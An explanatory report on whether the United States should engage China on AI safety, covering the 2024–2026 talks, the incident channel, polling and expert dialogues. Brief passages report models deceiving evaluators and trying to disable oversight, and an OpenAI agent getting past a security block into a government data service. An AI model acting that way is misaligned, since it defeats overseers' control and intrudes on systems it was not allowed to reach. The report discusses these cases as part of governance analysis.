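# Whether engaging China on AI safety is prudent or naive

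## What does engaging China on AI safety mean, and who is for and against it?

Engagement with China on AI safety means any deliberate contact between Americans and Chinese about the risks of artificial intelligence, from a meeting of scientists to a treaty limiting what either country may build. The two countries lead the world in AI and compete over it, commercially and militarily. Supporters of engagement think that some AI disasters would reach both countries whichever one they started in, so they see talks as a precaution. Opponents think Beijing will use the talks to gain technology, standing or time, or that the talks will distract Washington from staying ahead. The two governments held their first official talks in Geneva in 2024, with little result, and in May 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing to resume the talks.

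American politicians do not divide over this by party. Shortly after the Beijing summit, the news site Semafor gathered reactions from senators. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, backed the plan and hoped it would lead to some kind of international agreement. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was very wary because he doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Three senators are a small sample, but specialists and officials don't divide neatly by party either. Chris McGuire, who wants to put much more pressure on China before any deal, ran US-China AI policy in Joe Biden's National Security Council, while Donald Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, is leading the American side of the talks.

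The senators also had different kinds of engagement in mind. Lankford was thinking of an agreement, and Kim was thinking of a "baseline relationship" between two powers. Blumenthal's worry about theft makes the most sense if the two sides exchange technical material. Bessent had described the aim as working out best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, such as criminal or terrorist groups. A person could consistently favor one of these and oppose the rest.

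### The dangers and the technology

The talks concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This group changes every few months. In the spring of 2026 the leading example was Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Its developer, the American company Anthropic, gave it only to a vetted group of defensive partners, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

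One danger is misuse, in which a non-state actor uses an AI model to attack banks, for example, or to develop a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, points out in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that American developers' own evaluations record models trying to deceive evaluators and disable oversight. Most of this happened in controlled tests, and people disagree about how worrying it is.

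Export controls are US rules limiting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They matter because frontier models need enormous computing power, and McGuire estimates in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will produce only about 2 percent as much computing power in 2026 as American firms. McGuire also estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by eight months, a lag called the capability gap.

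Distillation is one way to narrow that gap. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without anyone having to steal the stronger model itself.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. In June 2026 the Beijing company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model close to the frontier, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). Nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Open-weight releases complicate Bessent's stated aim, because the simplest way for a criminal group to get a capable model is to download one.

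Verification means independently checking that the other side does what it promised. R Street explains in *AI Dialogue with China* that this is hard because, while an inspector can measure a warship's tonnage, a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its capability, and a research program that obeys a treaty looks the same from outside as one that breaks it. McGuire, who also worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, likewise thinks nobody could verify an AI agreement with China.

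### Forms of engagement, from the least to the most binding

The least demanding form of engagement is unofficial dialogue, which diplomats call Track 2. Scholars, scientists and former officials meet, but they can't commit a government to anything. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe one such trip in *Ahead of Beijing*. They went to China about two weeks before the May summit, as researchers and policy practitioners, to make the American case about loss of control.

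Official talks, or Track 1, are between government representatives. In the simplest kind, each side explains its concerns and neither promises anything. Even these talks have a use that doesn't depend on Beijing's goodwill. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials believe safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, though Beijing presumably learns something about Washington too.

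An incident channel is an agreed way for one government to warn the other quickly of a serious AI incident. It requires only a small promise and leaves each country free to build whatever it likes. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up such a channel, as part of a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI. R Street, which opposes any AI treaty, is comfortable with crisis channels and compares them to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

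Sharing testing methods goes further, because it gives the other country technical knowledge. Bessent expects the new dialogue to include it. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would start here, with the two sides comparing how they organize red teams. These groups deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem before release. Singer would not share how evaluators prompt models into disclosing sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. The line will not always be easy to draw, because a good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains some knowledge of how to make one.

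Another form of engagement is parallel domestic measures, where each government regulates its own developers and expects, or just hopes, that the other will do the same. Washington might require safety tests before a release, and Beijing might require the same of Chinese companies, with no treaty or inspectors. These measures burden a country's own companies, and the US government is less willing to accept them. Trump agreed to the incident channel when he met Xi at the White House in September 2026, but said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, the Straits Times reported.

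Binding limits are the most demanding form of engagement. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks the pact could work without trust. Each side would still need enough confidence that the other was also constrained, so the proposal depends on verification. Some binding limits would amount to pacing, which means deliberately moderating the speed of frontier development so that safety work can keep up.

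In 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest thing they have to a limit on AI, but it doesn't restrict what their companies build. McGuire doubts that either country would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

This order is rough, since a country can regulate at home without having spoken to the other, but it helps explain some of the disagreements. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, advises US officials to doubt that guardrails will constrain China if nobody can enforce or verify them. R Street warns against letting talks drift toward enforceable limits. If R Street is right that nobody can verify limits on AI, both pieces of advice count against a treaty and neither counts against a hotline, although they sound opposed. Nor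 does a good case for the hotline by itself justify a treaty. Blumenthal's fear of theft is a much stronger objection to joint work on testing than to a way of sending warnings.

The two governments also expected different conversations in Geneva, Singer writes. The Chinese side worked mainly through the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares Beijing's apparent view of the talks to its view of earlier climate dialogues, which it saw as both technical discussions and a way to steady the whole relationship. The White House and the State Department treated the meeting as a matter of national security and technology governance.

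MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, conclude that the new talks should stay modest. They want the two sides to exchange technical practice without negotiating, and would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. That would avoid a repeat of the Geneva mismatch, but it would also leave out open weights, which directly affect what non-state actors can obtain.

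### Four American positions

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, oppose cooperating with China on AI safety. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), they predict that Beijing would pretend to cooperate to get technology restrictions loosened, then break the agreements it signed. R Street would hold talks with China but sign no agreements, because a formal limit gives countries that cheat an advantage over those that comply.

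McGuire favors narrow talks on safety alongside tighter export controls, arguing that Beijing will bargain in good faith only once it is much further behind. Singer favors engaging now because a model built in either country can do catastrophic harm anywhere, and Chinese institutions have begun to study the most extreme risks.

| Position | Holder | Would accept | Would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
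| Refuse cooperation | de la Bruyère and Picarsic | Cooperation that China has first earned | Cooperation with Beijing on AI safety as things stand |
| Talk but sign nothing | R Street | Dialogue, voluntary norms, crisis channels | Enforceable limits on AI |
| Talk narrowly, tighten controls | McGuire | A safety-only dialogue now, an agreement once the US lead is wider | Any easing of export controls |
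| Engage now | Singer | Talks on extreme risks, starting with testing methods | Chips in exchange for safety promises, or a broad truce in the AI competition |

McGuire and Singer agree on more than their reputations as hawk and advocate suggest. Both want to limit talks to safety, accept that some dangers are shared, and oppose trading chips for promises. They disagree about whether the current Chinese government has any reason to negotiate seriously, which is at least partly a factual question. McGuire and R Street can sound alike, but McGuire sees pressure as a way to reach an effective agreement with China, while R Street wants to avoid an enforceable one.

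Beall, who was skeptical of broad cooperation when he went to China, takes a position between McGuire's and Singer's. He proposes a "competition floor". The United States would compete without restraint and tighten export controls above the floor, while the two governments would coordinate below it only on weaponized and runaway AI.

These four positions don't cover everyone. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a split among experts, some of whom think a safety dialogue would require the United States to loosen its chip controls. None of the four holders in the table would accept that.

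### What Americans tell pollsters

There is little polling on this exact question. The closest result comes from YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adult citizens in the week after the Beijing summit. Only 10% thought that US companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, while 53% thought they should not and 36% were unsure. For medical research, 39% favored sharing. None of the four positions proposes that companies hand over AI research, so the result does not show opposition to a hotline or to official talks.

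The public is friendlier toward engaging China in general. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that 57% of respondents to a July Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey favored friendly cooperation and engagement, while 40% preferred actively limiting the growth of China's power. The question did not mention AI.

Other pollsters have asked about safety and competition. About 8 in 10 adults told an AP-NORC poll that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. When a question sets the two goals against each other, the results are less stable:

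- In April 2026 a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, as Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports for the polling firm Change Research.
- In September a Politico poll found respondents split on whether slowing down was acceptable if it meant potentially falling behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

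The polls used different wording and came five months apart, so the gap between them need not mean that anyone changed their mind.

In June, the AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters through opt-in web panels and found that 55% favored international coordination with allies on AI standards. Majorities of both parties, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats, also supported export controls on AI to US adversaries. These results are about as consistent with McGuire's or Beall's position as with Singer's.

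The Chicago Council's figures show a split within the Republican Party as well as between the parties. Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 63% would rather limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans favor cooperation and engagement. Trump therefore restarted the talks against the general preference of his most loyal voters.

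## What came of the official talks in 2024 and 2026?

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and not again until September 2026, in New York. They have published very little about how the dialogue and incident channel they agreed to that month will work.

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American side. Yang Tao, a senior Foreign Ministry official, led the Chinese side. The two sides discussed the risks and global governance of AI, according to the Chinese state television report *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (央视新闻, 2026). They issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting.

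Chris McGuire recalls that Washington sent AI experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about American chip controls. McGuire worked on this policy, so his account isn't neutral, but the Chinese government's own summary confirms that its side objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI. His description of the Chinese delegation is less exact, because a diplomat led it but it also included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. The Americans also complained, about Chinese misuse of AI.

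McGuire takes the meeting as evidence that Beijing wasn't interested in talking about safety. If Singer is right that the two governments had expected different conversations, the problem was poor preparation, which could be fixed. One meeting can't show which of them is right. The 2026 talks are a somewhat better test, because Washington kept chip controls off the agenda.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

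Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The first part covers only the decision to launch, so either country may use AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets or write the intelligence summary that a president reads. The statement doesn't define human control or provide for inspections. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they promised to keep humans involved in both nuclear decisions and the actions that inform them.

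Advocates of engagement cite the Lima agreement as a model. The two governments reached it without trusting each other and without first settling their dispute over chips. China also changed its position more than the United States did, because Washington had already made a broader promise and Beijing had not.

Lima was arguably an exception, because neither country wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war, so neither gave anything up. Frontier AI is different because both governments want what an agreement would limit. For this reason, McGuire doubts that either would give up AI's advantages in other military fields. That doubt seems right, but it counts much more against limits on development than against promises that require little sacrifice, such as a promise to send warnings.

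### From Beijing to New York

Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting. The two governments' next exchange on AI came 28 months after the Geneva talks, under a different American president and between different kinds of officials.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. 央视新闻 reports that they agreed to hold government talks on it, while *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides raised the idea but did not formalize it. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, described the result as an agreement in principle, which would make both accounts roughly correct.

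Relations over AI then got worse. On September 8, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Beijing called the accusation groundless, but its negotiators still came to New York twelve days later.

On September 20, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy, for eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters there. Most of the agenda was about tariffs and investment. China's Commerce Ministry later described the AI portion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

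Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. The Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 reports in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) that Bessent expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in November. The aim was to reach a common understanding of the main AI risks, including loss of control over agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

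Moving AI into the trade talks put it before Bessent and He, who are senior enough to make a deal, unlike the officials in Geneva. But they also negotiate tariffs, so AI safety is now discussed alongside other things that each side wants from the other. That makes it harder to follow the advice of both McGuire and Singer to keep safety separate from everything else.

Officially, the separation held in New York. Greer said chip controls were not on the agenda, according to 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology news site. China attended on those terms so soon after the distillation accusation, which is weak evidence against the view that Beijing comes to AI talks only to complain about chips. The evidence is weak because He had plenty of other reasons to be in New York, and the public summaries don't include what the Chinese side raised.

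The commentary also offers a theory about why AI was on the agenda. On September 18, CNN reported that an analyst with US Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot that spring to process intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and stopped the operation. The talks in New York began two days after CNN's story, and the incident channel followed within a week.

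The dates don't prove much. Before CNN's story appeared, Bessent had said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China that weekend, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 16. American officials presumably knew about the ship long before CNN did, so it may still have influenced them, but neither government has connected it to the channel.

The episode bears on what the Lima statement can achieve. People made every decision to act against the ship, and they risked acting wrongly because they believed a false report. Human control worked in the end because a person caught the error, but a rule that only requires a human to make the decision would have allowed the boarding.

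### What the two governments published in September

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday, September 25. That day Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, wrote that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later came the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which announced a dialogue and an incident channel, and the Chinese State Council published its own version on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages. They match almost clause for clause, with these differences:

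| | Washington's text | Beijing's text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Most of this is trivial, since both texts describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither government promises in either text to test, delay or restrict a model. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls the November meeting the "next round", so both governments seem to count New York as the first.

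The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses only "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and a hotline reserved for incidents with such a system might never be used. The Trump administration uses the word for all AI, so the difference in wording probably has no practical effect. Still, Washington announced an agreement that doesn't appear in Beijing's version, and this happened again in November.

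The larger difference was over where the dialogue should lead. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Trump's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A few days later 中国经济网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on a state-run economic news site, proposed that the two countries use the dialogue to improve safety assessment and build rules for global governance. A commentary isn't a negotiating position, but on this evidence the two sides could repeat the mismatch of Geneva.

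Observers outside the two governments disagreed about the value of the September agreement. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a news report carried by the Manila Times, described the visit as more pomp than substance. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, had called the New York meeting a success simply because both sides had committed to continue. He expected substance only after they had built some trust, and thought harder subjects such as distillation and AI weapons could come later.

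ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that when the two governments agreed to set up the AI safety channel, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Earlier military hotlines between them have a patchy record, which helps explain why they were still working on this in 2026.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

The presidents met for the third time that year on November 19, in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The meeting was still warm. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug.

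Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He also said that day that he opposed strong regulations on the technology and would not allow them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Those statements are compatible if the guardrails are very light.

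Bessent was more specific in an interview the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's major achievements. Such an agreement would extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to all of warfare, and would count against McGuire's doubts about agreement outside the nuclear field.

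One reason for caution is that Bessent's wording shifted within one sentence from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". A rule covering any military decision would require a human to be involved each time a drone chose a target, while a rule covering major actions would let a commander approve an operation and leave the targets to software. An army that wanted autonomous weapons could accept the second rule without giving up much.

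The other reason is that the Chinese account doesn't contain the pledge. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article doesn't mention military decisions. Official summaries are selective, so the omission doesn't prove that Xi refused. But Chinese state television repeats the Lima commitment as something both presidents confirmed, whereas only the American side has described this pledge, which makes it weaker. If Beijing later denies having made it, Washington will have no shared text to point to.

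It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Neither Bessent's account of the trip nor the Chinese summary mentions a session of the dialogue. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Alternatively, specialists may have met without publicity.

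Neither account shows that the two sides compared methods for testing models before release, a topic that Beijing's public summary did not list. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The design of the incident channel

The incident channel is the most concrete product of the talks, and it may not exist yet. Around the start of October, Rudd told Chinese state television that the channel was, to Rudd's knowledge, already running. Bessent said in November that the governments were still establishing it. Bessent is closer to the work, so Rudd probably spoke too early or was referring to informal contacts.

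American and Soviet officials signed a memorandum for their hotline in June 1963 and had it working that August. By mid-November 2026, nearly eight weeks after the September agreement, the American and Chinese governments had not said publicly who would staff the AI channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

Bessent's Treasury isn't an obvious choice to handle an AI emergency outside the financial system. 虎嗅网 reported that, as of late September, no Chinese body had clearly taken responsibility for China's end of the line.

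It is harder to define which incidents should trigger an alert. Bessent first proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. The September texts refer to "incidents" without qualification, and in November Bessent spoke of a serious incident involving a country's own models. Different incidents would be reported under each definition. The cargo ship incident, for example, clearly involved national security, but a chatbot's factual error might not count as a serious incident involving a model. Some of the most useful warnings will also be embarrassing to send. Reporting the cargo ship incident would have required the United States to tell Beijing that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese vessel by mistake.

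Someone also has to decide whether an event meets the threshold. According to the Chinese commentary, who decides is the main unsettled question, and Beijing is likely to insist on reciprocity so that Washington can't define a serious threat by itself. If each government decides alone, it can stay silent whenever it likes, but deciding together would require them to share details of an event before agreeing that it qualifies.

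Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries that without a common understanding of how to respond to an alert, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without instructions, a message saying it was an accident would help only if Beijing could tell it from one an attacker would send.

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes fairly ordinary remedies: named contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents and procedures for emergency communication. Sun thinks the channel can work without strategic trust, because it requires only that both sides recognize a shared vulnerability. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would also start small, by sharing nonsensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even this. Manoj Harjani, who studies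 AI governance in Singapore, thinks both countries could easily establish the channel but doubts whether they will use it well.

Even a well-staffed channel depends on companies to report incidents, and so far no role for them has been announced. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data got past a security block on its own and entered non-public parts of a government data service. OpenAI has reported no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. The company noticed the intrusion only in August and told Australia on September 10, according to 央视新闻. Had the service been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing in June or July, because OpenAI would not yet have noticed the intrusion.

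## What have unofficial dialogues between experts achieved?

After Geneva, American and Chinese officials held no formal talks on AI for 28 months, but experts from the two countries kept meeting. These experts have produced definitions, crisis scenarios and joint warnings, and some brief officials directly. Some participants also say their meetings helped bring about the 2024 nuclear statement, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

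### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019, after a conference session on AI in Beijing, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister about starting a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October, with the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University as the Chinese host. Participants describe how the dialogue works in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (Brookings, 2025), the transcript of a public discussion. The teams had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They usually meet in third countries, and two private foundations have funded the dialogue.

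Most of the members who have spoken publicly are security specialists, not AI developers. Colin Kahl, who led the American team as of early 2025, was the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, draws on more than 20 Chinese experts, though not all of them attend each round.

Early on, each side wrote memos explaining how it understood particular topics. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue, thinks the memos on how AI can fail were in some ways the most influential. A military that thinks its rival doesn't understand the dangers may cut corners too, and these memos made that belief harder to hold.

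The teams then moved on to scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. In some games, Chinese and American players sat on the same team and tried to contain a crisis that an AI error had started. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider learned from the different worries each side raised.

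The dialogues' best-known product is a pair of separate glossaries, often called a common glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American experts' definitions, and Tsinghua publishes the Chinese ones. Even this work is slow. At the February 2025 round, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

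The definitions could be useful to governments. In the American glossary, "meaningful human control" of a weapon requires operators to make conscious decisions with enough information about the target. The officers who nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because of a false AI-generated report would have failed such a standard. Brookings published the definition 11 weeks before Biden and Xi met in Lima, but the leaders' statement on nuclear weapons did not define human control.

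R. David Edelman, an MIT scholar and former US official, looked back on seven years of the dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He thinks it has survived because both countries fear an unintended conflict and the misuse of AI by non-state actors, not because they trust each other. His colleague Ryan Hass added that some rounds seem to achieve nothing before progress comes suddenly. If he is right, the dialogue is hard to judge, because a lack of visible results doesn't show whether progress is coming.

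### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The other well-documented series brings together scientists and isn't strictly bilateral. Its founders are Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Each meeting has ended with a public statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* covers the first four, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text of the fifth.

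| Meeting | Subject | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Unacceptable risks from frontier AI | Coordinated research and regulation |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" | Incident reporting, emergency plans, proof of safety before release |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers | Mandatory safety tests, red lines that others can verify |
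| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Legally required testing, with delayed release where necessary |

Under the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
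- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The scientists wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs. They also wanted countries to get access to global markets only if their rules passed an international audit, and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Neither the US nor China has agreed to anything close to this. Meanwhile, AI systems have moved closer to the red lines. The London statement describes frontier systems carrying out offensive cyber operations that used to take specialists weeks, which is at least close to the fourth red line, on cyberattacks.

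The signatories are eminent, and some have influence over companies or governments. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed the Beijing statement, as did the chief executive of Zhipu, the head of research at ByteDance and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The Shanghai signatories included two staff members of a research institute under China's industry ministry and a researcher at Anthropic. But nobody from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek or Alibaba appears on the lists for the first four statements. The signatures also don't bind employers, so the Zhipu chief executive's support for red lines in 2024 is little evidence of how carefully Zhipu tested the open-weight model it released in 2026.

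### Did the experts bring about the nuclear statement?

*Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which Brookings published in April 2024, records the Brookings and Tsinghua teams' common understanding that humans, not AI, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The US and Chinese presidents said nearly the same thing seven months later. Kahl said the two leaders had endorsed a principle the experts had agreed on. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, went further and attributed the progress to the publication of the glossary.

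Forrest's version doesn't fit the dates. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so the governments were working on it long before the glossary came out in August 2024.

Kahl's more modest suggestion is harder to dismiss, because the experts had been discussing AI and nuclear weapons for years. But the American government didn't need persuading. It had made a broader promise in 2022, and before the presidents' November 2023 summit the China specialist Bonnie Glaser told reporters that the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).

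If the experts made a difference, it was probably in Beijing. Sullivan recalls that Chinese officials were suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and that agreeing to this one would separate China from Russia, which had opposed similar language. Chinese scholars who already supported the principle could have made it look less like an American trap, but the participants' published accounts contain no evidence that they did. Xiao, who spoke at the same event as Kahl, said only that the experts had come to understand and trust one another, and called their progress limited.

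Official accounts credit officials. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) mentions a "candid and constructive dialogue on AI" and cooperation at the United Nations. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also treats the statement as a result of the official talks. Sullivan calls unofficial dialogue valuable but no substitute for talks between governments. He has as much reason to credit the negotiators as Kahl has to credit the experts. The April 2024 note is better evidence than either man's memory, but it shows only that the experts agreed first.

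### Other signs of influence

A former American official who took part in a separate series of dialogues goes further, saying in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) that without unofficial dialogues AI probably would not have been among the main results of the November 2023 summit. The official says the subject was so complicated that staff on both sides had to become comfortable with it before recommending it to their leaders. The American team met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to see them again afterwards. Such contact makes influence possible, but the official is anonymous and is describing the value of their own work.

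After the Beijing meeting, the scientists also presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organizers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Zhang, one of the group's founders, says in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, including China's, have used the group's statements in making policy.

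The timing is at least consistent with this. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, a major Communist Party policy decision called for a system to supervise AI safety. An expert told China Media Project that they had not previously seen AI safety, in the sense of public safety, in such a high-level document. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "surprising convergence" between Chinese and Western views of frontier risks. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that by July 2026 Xi himself was calling for measures to prevent loss of control.

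General concern about AI could have reached Chinese leaders in many ways, though, including through the technology's own progress. Government adoption of the scientists' unusual proposals, such as the spending target or the audits tied to market access, would be stronger evidence of their influence, but the US-China texts of September 2026 contain neither. The texts do create an incident channel, which resembles the incident reporting that the Venice statement called for. Xiao also proposed emergency contact points for AI in an article dated September 3, 17 days before Bessent raised the channel in New York. But governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, so Bessent could have had the idea without the scientists or Xiao.

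### What sceptics doubt

The Chinese participants may not be able to speak freely. At the public event in 2025, a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed, and at first nobody answered. Schneider then said that the United States had published its policies and that the Americans were still waiting for China to do the same. In the Tsinghua essays of June 2026, Xiao asks Washington to change its mindset but makes no similar request of Beijing.

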